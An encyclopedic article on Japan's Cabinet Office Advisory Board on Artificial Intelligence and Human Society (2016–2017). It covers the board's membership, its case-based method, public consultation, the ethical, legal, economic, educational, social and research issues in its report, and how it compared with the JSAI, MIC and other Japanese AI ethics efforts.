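# Japan's Cabinet Office Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society (2016–2017)

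## How the board was set up, who sat on it and how it worked

Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) convened the twelve-member Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society (人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会) in May 2016 to consider how artificial intelligence would affect society. The board met six times, the last on 20 January 2017, and its report is dated 24 March 2017. Most members came from universities, and their fields ranged from machine learning to labour law. They listed issues for researchers, companies, ministries and the public to work on, but did not propose any rules.

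### Background in science policy

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), part of the Cabinet Office, steers Japan's science policy. Every five years the government adopts a Science and Technology Basic Plan that looks ten years ahead. The Cabinet approved the fifth plan on 22 January 2016. In it, the government set a target of 1 per cent of GDP for public research spending, 26 trillion yen in all, and used the name Society 5.0 for the society it hoped to build with the money. An appendix to the board's report, the Cabinet Office's *懇談会設置の背景*, reproduces the parts of the plan that led to the board's creation.

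Society 5.0 is numbered as the fifth stage after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. In it, digital and physical systems merge, and people get goods and services that fit their needs whatever their region, age, sex or language. The government expected Society 5.0 to bring both economic growth and solutions to social problems. Yuko Harayama, a full-time member of CSTI and the board's chair, wrote in *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* (原山 2017) that people are at the core of the idea and everyone takes part.

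The sixth chapter of the plan discusses ethical, legal and social questions. It lists AI with genetic diagnosis and regenerative medicine as fields in which using a technology increasingly requires a decision by society as a whole. The government committed itself to opening formal and informal channels of communication between the parties concerned, and to supporting research that combined the humanities and social sciences with the natural sciences. It would use the results to forecast benefits, costs and unintended uses, and only then consider new institutional arrangements and take any necessary measures.

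A yearly strategy followed on 24 May 2016, six days before the board first met. In it, the government told CSTI to examine the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI. The ELSI approach began with research on the human genome.

The board covered the first half of the plan's sequence. It sat under the Cabinet Office minister responsible for science and technology policy. Its short terms of reference limited members to technology that existed or would exist soon, so distant prospects such as superintelligence were outside its remit. Members were to work from concrete cases, weigh benefits against risks, and consider developments abroad and the opinions of many people.

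The board was a kondankai, an informal discussion group with less standing than a statutory council. At its last meeting, recorded in full in 内閣府's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回）議事録* (2017), board member Fumio Shimpo said that such a broad discussion had been possible because the board was only a kondankai, not a study group, deliberative council, committee, strategy council or policy council. Shimpo made the remark amid a good deal of mutual thanks and offered no comparison with a more formal body, but the point has some merit. Noriyuki Yanagawa told the same meeting that members differed widely on whether particular problems were two, five or ten years away, and on how much they would matter. Members would have had to settle these differences if the board had been drafting a rule.

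Shimpo also wanted the board to present the report plainly as the start of a discussion, because Shimpo had found that people complain about how little the writers of reports on new subjects achieve.

### Members and meetings

The appendix gives the affiliations below, as they stood at the time.

| Member | Field | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Yuko Harayama (chair) | Science and innovation policy | CSTI |
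| Noriko Arai | Mathematics and AI | National Institute of Informatics, Research Center for Community Knowledge |
| Arisa Ema | Science and technology studies | University of Tokyo, Komaba Organization for Educational Excellence |
| Kazuo Hashimoto | AI systems engineering | Waseda University, Research Strategy Center |
| Izumi Hayashi | Intellectual property law | Sakurazaka Law Offices |
| Yutaka Matsuo | Deep learning | University of Tokyo, Graduate School of Engineering |
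| Toru Nishikawa | AI industry | Preferred Networks (president and chief executive) |
| Shinya Ouchi | Labour law | Kobe University, Graduate School of Law |
| Fumio Shimpo | Information and robot law | Keio University, Faculty of Policy Management |
| Shoko Suzuki | Philosophy of education | Kyoto University, Graduate School of Education |
| Masazumi Wakatabe | Economics and its history | Waseda University, Faculty of Political Science and Economics |
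| Noriyuki Yanagawa | Economics | University of Tokyo, Graduate School of Economics |

Lawyers and economists together outnumbered the people who built AI systems. Trade unions, consumer groups and patients' organisations had no seat. Business had one, held by Nishikawa of Preferred Networks. Nishikawa is not on the attendance list for the September 2016 meeting in 内閣府's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）* (2016), and also missed the October and January meetings. Preferred Networks had, however, given a presentation at the third meeting.

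Eight government bodies had observer status: the Cabinet Secretariat's IT strategy office, the intellectual property strategy headquarters, and the ministries responsible for communications (MIC), education and science, health and labour, agriculture, economy and industry, and transport. All but the economy ministry sent officials to the final meeting. Some observers had their own AI projects, and MIC's was the most advanced.

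At the first meeting, on 30 May 2016, the members gave presentations and heard about work elsewhere in government. On 5 July they discussed working from cases. The third meeting, on 28 July, was closed to the public and covered uses of AI in finance, transport and manufacturing. On 6 September the members discussed the cases, the debate overseas and the public's comments. On 18 October they discussed the issues that the cases had in common. In January 2017 they reviewed a draft report, then left the final wording to Harayama.

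### The case table

The secretariat's method was to collect cases in detail, narrow them to typical ones, and look for recurring issues. The members chose four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and conversation between people and machines or between people through machines. They chose these partly because they touched daily life and partly because Japanese industry was strong in them. An early case file, the Cabinet Office's *事例別の検討について*, covers only the first three, with finance and communication to follow. Finance later became part of personal services, alongside medicine.

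The secretariat described a near future for each field and examined it from six viewpoints. The ethical, legal and social viewpoints came from ELSI. The board added economy because of the likely effects on industry and jobs, education because of the children who would live in that future, and research because it hoped to learn something useful to developers.

The result was a large table, the Cabinet Office's *共通する論点の抽出* ("Extraction of Common Issues"), with a part for each viewpoint and a column for each field. It covers nine cases: automated cars, ride-sharing and automated delivery; factories and creative works; medical diagnosis, credit screening and recommendation systems; and a single case for conversation, the dialogue agent. The questions each case raised are listed beside it. The secretariat framed similar questions in the same colour and wrote the issue they shared in the rightmost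 column.

Automated driving appears in every part of the table. In the modest near-future scenario, a car uses cameras, radar, GPS and outside traffic data to control its speed and steering on motorways and in jams, makes up for an older driver's slower reflexes, and stops safely if the driver can no longer cope. The scenarios behind the table come from a longer Cabinet Office file, *事例の検討* ("Examination of Cases"), where they are much more vivid.

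- **Ethics.** Who sets a car's priorities in an emergency, and should people keep every emergency decision except stopping? In the file, a driver in their sixties is riding through town when a boy runs out from behind a utility pole. The car cannot stop in time. It can hit the boy, or swerve into the pole and injure the driver.
- **Law.** Who is responsible for an accident at each level of automation? A car at level 3, which drives itself but may hand control back, brakes and changes lane to avoid a pedestrian. A lorry with a human driver hits it from behind and kills the person in the car. Can anyone hold the manufacturer liable?
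- **Economy.** Manufacturers take on more product liability. Insurers price their policies on the driver's age and record, which stops making sense once the usual cause of an accident is software.
- **Society.** May the state compel older people to use automated cars? The file also has drivers of old and new cars irritating and frightening each other, a conflict it likens to the one between smokers and non-smokers.
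- **Education.** Drivers need to learn how to share control with a machine and how far to trust it. One scenario is a collision after a driver took a mere driving aid for full automation.
- **Research.** Engineers need defences against hacking and a clear way to pass control between car and driver. In the file an attack switches off the driving aids of every car on the same system at once, at motorway speed.

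The secretariat compared such cases across fields to identify general issues. Similar liability questions arise in all the other fields, such as when a power-assist suit malfunctions, a diagnosis is wrong, or a dialogue agent or translation program misunderstands its user. The secretariat combined these into one legal issue, stating that responsibility should be divided clearly for each level of the technology as it advances, with insurance for the remaining uncertain risks. The entry also includes the risk of *not* using AI, a point Arai had pressed.

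The secretariat thought the table kept the discussion realistic, but admitted that it was not exhaustive. Harayama valued being able to go back from an abstract sentence to the case behind it. At the fifth meeting, Suzuki said that reading one field down through all six viewpoints gives a picture of a whole society, and hoped that young people would start their own discussions from there (内閣府, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第５回）議事録（案）*, 2016).

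The abstraction also caused problems, for example in the sentence on insurance. Arai objected in January that a motorist who buys compulsory cover has no idea how the car's software works, so the question seemed more like one of product liability. An insurer's payment also doesn't settle whether anyone should build such a car. Ouchi asked whether the text meant private or social insurance, and civil or criminal responsibility, and warned that specialists would find many flaws in it. Harayama answered that the board wanted an approach, not technical detail, but sent the passage back for redrafting. The six viewpoints also overlapped. Ouchi found economic and educational material in the social part, and Harayama conceded that no classification could separate the topics completely.

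### What the public contributed

The board consulted the public in three ways. From 7 to 31 July 2016, the Cabinet Office ran an online questionnaire open to anyone and received 110 submissions. On 13 October, members, outside experts and students discussed the shared issues at a workshop. From late November, staff at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo's Odaiba district, held short sessions for visitors among the permanent exhibits.

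Atsushi Ozawa of Miraikan reported on the museum's sessions at the board's last meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. By then the museum had held 33 sessions, which drew about 150 people and 270 written opinions, and it planned to continue until at least mid-February. Its staff had prepared a story set ten years ahead for each of the board's four fields, about a self-driving car, an AI novelist, AI in medicine and an AI conversation partner. They explained what AI was, asked visitors to imagine it in their own lives, and had them fill in worksheets. Participants included small children, elderly people and some foreigners.

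Hopes and worries were about equally common, and many people had both. One visitor with a licence but no driving practice wanted to ride in an automated car, but felt uneasy unless it was 100 per cent safe. Comments about social issues were the most common, and a few raised points the board had missed. One person wrote that it would be sad if a driverless car, rather than their parents, picked them up on a visit home. Another feared that novels made to order for each reader would leave people with no books in common to talk about.

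Ozawa said that the opinions closely matched the board's own discussion, but the match is weaker support than it seems. Miraikan had based its stories on the board's four fields, after interviewing members and other experts, and had sorted the answers under the board's six viewpoints, so a fair amount of the agreement was built in. The participants had also chosen to visit a science museum and then to join a session of four or five people, so their comments do not show what the Japanese public thought. The comments are useful as a source of ideas, and the two about parents and novels are good examples.

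Visitors had written on the worksheets that medical AI would prescribe treatments that were sure to work, and had wondered what doctors would be for. Arai, who had worked on an AI that took university entrance exams, thought these comments showed that people mistook statistical methods for intelligence, and that explaining the difference was part of the board's job.

### Recommendations and dual use

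The members disagreed about the draft's purpose. The secretariat had written that the aim was to organize the issues from the standpoint of different parties, not to supply answers. Wakatabe asked for more, as he had at an earlier meeting. He argued that although some points would inevitably be firmer than others, the members agreed on enough to put forward something like policy proposals, perhaps in the closing chapter. He saw employment as the obvious candidate, and wanted that chapter to treat education and employment policy together, alongside competition, regulation and industrial policy.

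Ouchi argued that if the report was to make recommendations to particular ministries, it should contain a strong message that employment and education policy must work together, because retraining does little for workers whom the labour market fails to match with jobs. Most of the discussion was about calming public anxiety about AI, but Ouchi's demand came from a worry few others voiced, that companies were too relaxed about AI. Ouchi thought the government should plan for a fairly pessimistic scenario.

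Harayama replied that concrete recommendations to ministries were difficult at this stage, because MIC and others were holding their own discussions and several board members sat on those bodies. Harayama offered instead to change the wording. The report could describe what any policy ought to take into account, above all that measures in different areas affect each other, but it would not tell a ministry to adopt a given policy. Wakatabe had said in advance that the decision was the chair's, and Harayama's answer stood. The answer fits the standing of a kondankai. The informality that let members range so widely, as Shimpo argued, also gave them little ground for telling a ministry what to do.

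Ema thought dual use, the use of civilian technology for military or other harmful purposes, was the issue that other countries discussed and the board did not. Ema raised it at the outset and again in October, asking that the report at least mention it and saying that having no discussion at all was the worst course. Harayama agreed that the subject was important and that the board had not discussed it, but said that it was delicate and that similar mixed groups abroad rarely made it a main topic either.

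In January Ema made a milder suggestion, that if dual use was hard to include, the social part of the report could at least mention that people may use a technology in ways its designers never foresaw. Matsuo, just back from a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, added that the board had never made clear whether it assumed malicious users, whereas cybersecurity specialists always do. Harayama called dual use homework that the board had not managed to do, and said that they might state this in the report.

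The January case file includes, under manufacturing, the question of whether anyone should use AI to build fully autonomous weapons, with a scenario in which a war has no natural stopping point because nobody involved feels guilt. The secretariat did not include the question in the table, and none of the issue headings in the final report, 内閣府's *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書* (2017), mentions weapons or dual use. Ema's milder request was in line with the Fifth Basic Plan, in which the government had set itself the task of forecasting "unintended uses".

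## What the 2017 report says and recommends

The report has five chapters. In the first, the board explains why AI needed a discussion of its own. In the second, it surveys work in Japan and abroad, and in the third, it sets out its method. The fourth chapter covers the six sets of issues, and the fifth is a one-page conclusion. The secretariat kept the draft to about 21,000 characters so that anyone could read it in an hour or two, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the last meeting. It moved the detail to an appendix of more than 120 pages.

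In October Yanagawa had asked what made AI different from earlier inventions, and the secretariat put the members' answers in the first chapter. AI can do things that people thought required intelligence, and it improves very quickly. It also works inside other services, where users cannot see it, so a company may use AI without its customers knowing or advertise AI that it does not use.

The board mostly writes "AI technologies" (人工知能技術) instead of "AI". Maruyama of Preferred Networks had warned that "AI" alone made readers think a real artificial intelligence already existed. Arai welcomed the change in January, but noticed that the draft still used both terms and asked for an explanation at the start. Arai, Yanagawa and Ouchi (2016) had already made the same distinction in *AI時代の人間の強み・経営のあり方*. They wrote that AI, strictly defined, would be an artefact that performs all human intellectual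 activities at least as well as people do, and that nobody had a theory for building one. "AI technologies" are what engineers produced while trying to build it. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), Preferred Networks pointed out that search and parsing algorithms once counted as AI and are now ordinary computing, so anyone discussing "AI" should specify which systems they mean.

Few passages in the report are recommendations in the usual sense. The Cabinet Office published a case table whose last column gives the January wording of all the issues. The firm sentences in that column end in "is necessary" or "should", and many others end in something like "it would probably be useful to consider". The headings in the final report mostly repeat this wording. Where they differ, a member had often asked for the change.

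### Ethical issues

AI can make decisions faster, more accurate and less subject to human bias, but the board wants people to balance human and machine judgement according to the situation. It expects both that balance and people's ethical views to shift as the technology improves. In one example, a shared taxi's software decides who gets home first based on geography and fare. The board asks whether the software should also consider a passenger's disability or sudden illness, and who should set the order.

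The other main concern is that AI may steer or rank people without their knowledge. In the case table, someone follows a recommendation system while believing they are acting of their own will, and a bank's software grades people by their credit. In the appendix, where the Cabinet Office collected members' comments, one member asks how far businesses may go in selling romance and cites a television documentary about a man who fell in love with the chatbot Xiaoice. The board concluded only that such practices probably need ethical examination, especially when the person is unaware of them.

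Matsuo and Hashimoto objected that advertisers already influence people in this way and that the problem is not unique to AI. That is true, although people can usually recognise an advertisement.

The board takes no position on the value of AI-made works. A reader may be moved by a novel, then feel manipulated on learning that a machine helped write it. The members ask for attention to how society comes to judge such works, and for places where people can discuss the question.

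### Legal issues

For AI close to everyday use, the January wording firmly recommends dividing responsibility for accidents, but says only that insurance would "probably" help. Both measures are meant to stop companies from holding back out of fear for their reputation. The passage doesn't say who should act, though mainly legislators, courts and insurers could.

In one example from the members' comments, an automated car mistakes the bag of a new brand of sweets for a child and brakes hard, and another car runs into it. The software had learned from past data, which did not include the new bag. Another comment is that it would be difficult to hold a developer or manufacturer responsible for a decision the system made beyond human control, because negligence law depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

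Arai did not think insurance was enough. At the October meeting, Arai described a power-assist suit that reads electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. If the suit causes an accident, it may be impossible to tell a statistical misreading of the signals from a malfunction. Automated cars may reduce deaths overall but still kill a few people in bizarre ways, and unlike patients who try a new treatment, these people have not accepted the risk. Arai wanted the board to consult legal scholars again. Hayashi mentioned a mock trial that a society of mechanical engineers had held in September. The secretariat had looked into the trial and learned that it, too, was mainly about compensation through insurance, because the question of who was responsible was too complex for the time available.

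For January the secretariat added a footnote on accidents with no clear culprit, and the members argued about where it belonged. Hayashi wanted it marked as a matter for the future, because the main text already left uncertain risks to insurance. Arai replied that every manufacturer working on level 4, where a car drives itself under set conditions without human help, was facing the problem now. Two makers' cars might act differently in the same situation because they had learned from different data, whether or not the engineers intended it. Hayashi then asked whether the footnote meant accidents that insurance could not cover, and Arai wondered who would take out the policy. A secretariat official was thinking of both manufacturers' policies and compulsory motor insurance.

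Ouchi thought the footnote framed the question badly. Ouchi saw the difficulty as deciding what a person must have done to be held responsible, and thought the board should at least show that it recognized this, even if it had no answer.

The final heading still pairs clear responsibility with insurance, as it did in January. But insurance can compensate a victim without anyone establishing fault, so it cannot settle who was at fault. Shimpo had also asked the secretariat to begin its summary of the legal issues with the use of AI, because readers might otherwise assume that AI causes accidents, but the fourth chapter still puts accidents first.

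One member compared the risk of not using AI to the risk of transfusing blood without testing it for HIV, a test that is now routine. As AI becomes normal practice, a hospital or company that doesn't use it may be held responsible for the consequences.

The board sees a trade-off between using data and protecting privacy. After the 2011 earthquake, Honda collected data from car navigation systems and worked with Google to show which roads were passable. Medical or financial data, however, can also reveal things about a person's relatives. In the January text, the board recommends considering laws, contracts or guidelines that would allow both use and protection, and asks Japan to work out its position on rights such as data portability and the right to be forgotten. It also invites the government to consider using AI in its own services. University Journal Online, in a short summary of the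 final report, describes legislation on data use and protection as indispensable, which is firmer than the January text.

Shimpo pointed out that even newly amended Japanese law did not contain these rights, so the board could only treat them as subjects for international discussion. Shimpo was more worried about profiling, including its use to predict crime, and proposed that the heading cover privacy as well as personal information. The secretariat adopted word for word one of Shimpo's suggested headings, which mentions privacy but not profiling.

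The board also asks who should own what AI helps to make, since the algorithm's developer, the provider of the training data and the system's user may all have contributed. It suggests that contracts and guidelines might be a better way to share the rewards than exclusive rights. According to one member, it is hard to tell works made with AI as a tool, which carry rights, from works made by AI alone, which do not.

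Finally, the board says Japan may have to rethink basic legal concepts. After Matsuo asked for an example, the secretariat added one from labour law, which protects employees and may not suit a workforce with many more self-employed people. The final heading distinguishes between interpreting the law, amending it and rethinking its concepts.

### Economic issues

The board expects AI to change the tasks within jobs more than it eliminates jobs. Its main worry is whether people can move to the new work. Staff who check loan applications, for example, will need other skills once software does the checking. If workers cannot learn new skills, unemployment and a labour shortage may occur at the same time.

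On employment, the board addresses workers, companies and the state separately. It hopes that workers will develop abilities that AI lacks and become better at changing jobs. It says companies need to make decisions and redeploy staff faster, and to consider more flexible work such as telework. In one of its firmest sentences, it says the state should train people for labour mobility and give them opportunities to learn. The board leaves open whether Japan also needs new macroeconomic policies or a stronger safety net, and it mentions basic income only as a possibility in the case table.

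The board could not go much further because its members disagreed about unemployment, as their comments show. One member wrote that AI will not increase unemployment, because the unemployment rate depends on the quality of macroeconomic policy. Another called technological unemployment structural and macroeconomic policy a short-term response.

Ouchi thought companies were too relaxed about AI and wanted the report to state that they could not compete internationally without it. Arai and two colleagues had explained the danger in more detail. Japanese office jobs often have no clear inputs, outputs or measure of success, which makes them look hard to automate. But a foreign company that defines the same work clearly can give part of it to AI and offer the service more cheaply. The Japanese company then loses business, and its staff indirectly lose their jobs to AI. Japanese employers have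 also been expected to retrain and transfer regular staff before dismissing them, and the three doubted that this system could continue unchanged.

Ouchi's comments changed the final text. The January heading on the state's role mentioned education policy, and the secretariat added employment policy. Ouchi had also complained that the social issues came between two discussions of employment, one under economy and one under education, and in the final report education comes directly after economy.

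### Educational issues

The board wants users to understand what AI does well, where it fails and who is responsible for its failures. For example, a patient who receives a prediction of future illness has to understand it and decide what to do about it.

The more ambitious request is for education policymakers to find out what current AI cannot do and consider a curriculum based on that evidence. The January wording lists understanding meaning deeply, imagining unfamiliar things from one's own experience, finding the problem that needs solving, and communicating in joint work. It calls a review of school education urgent because educating children takes years and AI changes quickly. It also raises the question of which basic skills children still need for their development even if a machine has them.

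Arai and colleagues explain the reasoning more clearly in their paper. A machine-learning system needs plenty of suitable data, and people must define its input, its output and what counts as a correct answer. Looking for cancer on an X-ray meets these conditions, but most of a nursery teacher's work does not. They argued that schools had spent much of their effort on memorisation and routine processing, which people do badly and machines do well. They proposed monitoring AI research, measuring human abilities, and using the findings from both to design education.

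In practice, the monitoring matters most, because a list of things AI cannot do may be out of date before a child who starts school under it leaves. Ema separately objected that the draft seemed to be about children and young people. Adults need to learn too, and Ema had heard of driving schools that were beginning to teach people who had bought automated cars.

### Social issues

The board considers it important that people can freely choose whether to use AI. It calls for considering labels that show where AI is in use and ways for people to have their data deleted. It also wants people with different views to keep talking to each other. Ema had asked in January which values a diverse society could still share, and the final heading includes dialogue about "values that can be shared".

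The board uses "AI divide" to mean a gap between people who have the knowledge or money to benefit from AI and people who do not. Its example is ride-sharing, which ought to help people who have trouble getting around. But those who do not know how to book it end up worse off if ordinary taxis disappear or become expensive. The January text calls for policies to prevent this, though in milder terms.

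Officials and members had already changed this passage. In October the government's deputy chief information officer objected that a draft seemed to require everyone to have correct knowledge of AI, when few drivers fully understand their cars. The January version accepts that not everyone can acquire the necessary skills. Arai also thought the passage was weak, because companies mostly sell AI to other companies, so consumers encounter it inside a product and cannot see it to avoid it. Consumers' own knowledge would help only after they were told that the product contained AI.

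The secretariat added discrimination to the final heading on the divide. Examples include people who are disadvantaged because of illnesses they are predicted to develop, and people who get a worse credit rating because they refuse to share their data. The last social concern is dependence on AI, along with excessive trust in it or rejection of it. The board treats these as possibilities and suggests responding with accurate information, public discussion and education.

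### Research issues

The board makes its most direct requests to researchers. It expects them to work to high ethical standards, follow the codes of their societies and institutions, and account for what they do. They should develop better security and privacy protection, ways for people to keep control of AI, smooth handovers between person and machine, and systems that can explain their reasoning. Researchers and the media should describe benefits and risks without slanting them. The government needs to support basic research, open science and open data, so that Japan does not depend on a single approach such as machine learning.

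Hashimoto thought the draft's idea of transparency was too narrow. Even if an engineer can trace every step of a computation, that may not explain the decision to society. In the case of the shared taxi, a passenger could not learn from a list of probabilities why it was fair to take someone else home first. Hashimoto wanted social scientists to help work out what counts as an explanation. The need was greatest for autonomous systems that learn from their own decisions and share what they learn with other systems, because people might be unable to trace anything.

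Harayama replied that the board had in mind a balance between people and AI, with people making the final judgement, and offered to check the wording. Arai thought it unreasonable to expect a company to answer for everything that might happen once its product was connected to other products, and said this should be a separate research subject. The final heading lists transparency with security, privacy and controllability, as it did in January.

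### The essay on superhuman AI

The report has a boxed essay titled "Will AI surpass humans?" (人工知能は人間を超えるか？) between its second and third chapters. Wakatabe had said in October that films such as *Terminator*, however far-fetched, made people afraid of AI. Harayama proposed a box to show that the board had not ignored the subject.

The essay's main argument is that programs pursue the goals people give them and cannot set their own. After collecting experts' opinions, the secretariat had concluded that superintelligence was very unlikely to develop from existing techniques such as machine learning, and that a threat to humanity was not a realistic prospect for decades. The essay still concludes that discussion based on the actual state of the technology can exist alongside discussion of the worst case, however improbable, and that people should consider how the two relate.

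In a comment in the appendix, one member extends the argument about goals, saying that AI will not run out of control if people choose the goal properly. But choosing it properly may be the hard part. Matsuo told the January meeting about researchers at the Asilomar conference who wanted machines to learn human values from human behaviour. Psychologists there replied that people often do not act according to the values they profess.

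By late 2026, the premise that AI is limited to narrow tasks no longer holds. *AI White Paper 2.0*, a Liberal Democratic Party document, describes AI agents that make their own plans towards a given goal, use other software, check the results and choose their next step. People still supply the goal in that description, but these changes make the forecast of several safe decades much harder to defend.

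### Advice on the transition

In the conclusion, the board compares its task to steering AI rather than braking it, and hopes that dealing with people's concerns will let Japan gain as much as possible from the technology. Harayama had explained in October that this would be difficult for government because policymakers usually think of a transition followed by a stable period, but with AI the next technology arrives before the transition ends.

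The board therefore advises continued review as the technology develops. Ema had added a warning under economic issues that AI might make some things less efficient while law, ethics and society adjusted to it. The January text calls for a quick response when that happens. The board also wants countries to discuss which values they could share, and asks researchers, government, companies, teachers and ordinary users each to decide what they should do.

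## How the board differed from other Japanese AI ethics efforts

Unlike most of the other Japanese bodies that discussed AI between 2014 and 2018, the board left each group to decide what it should do. Several of the other bodies were writing codes, principles or contract terms for a particular audience. The board was also the third of these efforts to begin, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an article by Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues in the papers for the board's fourth meeting. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the researchers' professional body, started in 2014, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) in 2015, and the Cabinet Office in May 2016.

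| Convener | Members | Subject | Output | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office (the board) | Twelve people, mostly academics | Near-term AI and society | Report listing issues | Ministries, companies, researchers, teachers, users | None |
| JSAI | AI researchers, two writers, a consultant | Researchers' conduct | Nine-article guidelines | JSAI members | Professional duty, without checks |
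| MIC | Academics, later also companies | AI systems connected to networks | Nine draft principles | AI developers, through international talks | Non-binding soft law |
| Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters | Expert committee | Rights in data, trained models and AI-made works | Report | Government | Advice on the law |
| Education ministry | Research teams | Research on AI and society | Eleven funded projects | Researchers | Funding |
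| Economy ministry | Industry bodies, AI start-ups, an academic chair | Contracts for data and AI | Contract guidelines | Companies | Voluntary |
| Keidanren, the business federation | Business representatives | Use of AI by business | Principles, still under discussion in May 2018 | Mainly business | None yet |

### JSAI's code for researchers

JSAI's work began after its journal's editors held a cover design competition and chose a picture of a robot maid in the form of a young woman, holding a broom and a book. Many people called the picture sexist. Ema, a JSAI member, then persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee, as James Wright recounts in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023). By 2016 the committee had nine members, including Matsuo and Ema, as well as a science-fiction novelist and a science writer. Matsuo chaired the committee when it completed the guidelines.

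In slides from 2016, the committee said it was also acting because AI was booming and someone outside the field might issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought. The members did not want AI ethics to become a political or marketing tool, and concluded that researchers needed a public voice of their own. They offered a code of ethics to give people something definite to argue about.

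The committee wrote its June 2016 draft for everyone who researched or developed AI. It then held a public debate, took comments online, and consulted ethicists and the journal's editors. The final version, which JSAI's board approved in February 2017, applies only to the society's members.

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) requires JSAI members to respect privacy, be fair, and explain the limits of their systems truthfully. They must check the effects of what they build and warn society if they find a danger. They may not use AI intending to harm others, and must try to prevent others from misusing their work. Anyone who discovers and reports misuse should suffer no loss for doing so.

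The board had left misuse for future work, even though Matsuo and Ema sat on both bodies. A professional society can tell its members not to harm people without taking a position on national defence, which may have made the subject easier for JSAI. But the guidelines do not mention weapons or military funding, so they address only part of the question Ema had put to the board. Matsuo said in May 2018 that the society would discuss national security with a specialist at its next annual conference, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018).

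The ninth and last article requires AI itself to follow the same policies as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Matsuo (2017) compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and explained that the committee wanted to provoke discussion about what it would mean for a machine to belong to society or comply with an ethical code. Matsuo thought that Japanese readers could easily imagine such a machine because they had grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. The board's terms of reference kept it from considering this kind of future.

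The guidelines say that members "shall undertake and comply with" them, but Matsuo wrote that JSAI had no pressing plan to check papers or research projects for compliance. The immediate aim was to open a dialogue with the public. Matsuo quoted Shun Tutiya, a panellist at the June debate, who had praised JSAI for making it known that researchers want a better society and "are not mad scientists". Wright points out that the final text doesn't mention sexism, the original cause of the controversy. The article on fairness warns that AI may create new inequality and discrimination, but it covers the technology's effects, not the society's own membership or cover art.

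### MIC's principles for developers

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) wanted a text that other governments could accept. In February 2016 it convened a conference on "AI networking", by which it meant connecting AI systems to the internet and to each other. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired the conference, and all its members were researchers. The ministry's *報告書 2016 ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) describes four stages. First, a single AI system goes online, and then several systems begin to cooperate. Later, AI networks connect with people's brains and bodies and extend human abilities, and finally people and AI networks live together in every part of society. The last two stages go well beyond the near future to which the board limited itself.

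The Group of Seven (G7) communications ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, a month before the board's first meeting. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's communications minister, gave them eight draft principles for AI developers, covering transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, support for users, and accountability. She proposed that the G7 countries develop such principles with international organisations like the OECD, and the other ministers agreed.

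In May and June the Japanese Cabinet approved three strategies that called for further discussion of AI's social and ethical issues. Two of them also mentioned principles for AI development. A work schedule for one of the strategies lists MIC and the Cabinet Office as responsible. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Masaki Fukuda of MIC told the board in January 2017 that the ministry's conference had based its work on these decisions since they were made.

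By the time the board began, MIC already had draft principles and foreign governments willing to discuss them. This was probably one reason the board did not write its own principles. In its January draft, the board instead told researchers to follow guidelines of the kind MIC was preparing.

In October 2016 MIC replaced its conference with a larger one, the Conference toward AI Network Society, and invited companies to join the academics. One subcommittee worked on the principles and another on the effects of AI in different sectors. The main conference and its subcommittees held 15 meetings in total by June 2017. The members added a ninth principle, collaboration, under which developers should consider whether their systems can connect and work with others. Fukuda explained that the proposed addition would emphasise the benefits of networks.

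MIC published the draft guidelines for research and development in July 2017. The obligations are mild, as developers in the draft of the conference's 2017 report need only "pay attention to" transparency, "take care" that their systems do not injure people, and "endeavour" to be accountable. MIC offered the guidelines for international discussion as non-binding guidance, or soft law, and left detailed rules for each sector to separate discussions.

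One person who helped draft the principles told Wright that some computer scientists said people would be unable to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said people must control it. The group therefore chose abstract, non-binding language that both sides could accept, according to this person. MIC's method produced a text but left less of the disagreement visible than the board's method of listing questions.

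### Ownership, contracts, research and business

Two government bodies considered who should own what AI helps to make, a question the board had raised. In its May 2016 plan, the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters concluded that existing law gives no rights in novels and music that AI produces by itself, but that Japan might later need some legal measure against free riding. In October it set up a committee, which Hayashi and Yanagawa joined, to study AI-made works along with training data, AI programs and trained models. The committee's March 2017 report recommended detailed work on making training data easier to create and on protecting trained models. It asked only for further study of actual cases of AI-made works, so it got little further than the board on that question.

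The economy ministry concentrated on contracts, which the board had suggested as an alternative to exclusive rights. In May 2017 it published guidelines on data contracts between companies, then extended them to AI in 2018. Companies had complained that a large firm's business, research, legal and patent departments could take a year to agree among themselves when the firm wanted to develop something with an AI start-up. To keep the discussion practical, the ministry collected six real cases about data and five about AI, under confidentiality agreements.

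In one case, a large company supplied data and money to a foreign start-up, which wrote the learning algorithm. The company wanted to keep control of the result, while the start-up wanted to patent its algorithm and sell it elsewhere. The ministry listed several ways to settle this, such as sharing profits or barring the start-up from serving competitors for a limited time. It did not tell companies which to choose, but a company lawyer could use the options in a negotiation. The board had also worked from cases, but it used imagined ones to identify general issues.

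The education ministry funded research through RISTEX, a centre for research on science, technology and society at the Japan Science and Technology Agency. RISTEX chose 11 of the 67 proposals it received in its first round, five as three-year projects and six as one-year planning studies. Ema led a project to build a prototype system for giving researchers feedback while they develop a technology. Shimpo led another to propose future social institutions after discussions with the people concerned. Other teams studied patients' emotional reactions to medical risk information from AI, and the idea of responsibility in ancient Greek philosophy.

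Kiyoshi Kurihara of the education ministry told the board that this funding could be a way to take up policy proposals such as its own. The board had made few proposals, but its unanswered questions were well suited to research. For example, a ministry guideline could hardly settle Hashimoto's question about what society should accept as an explanation.

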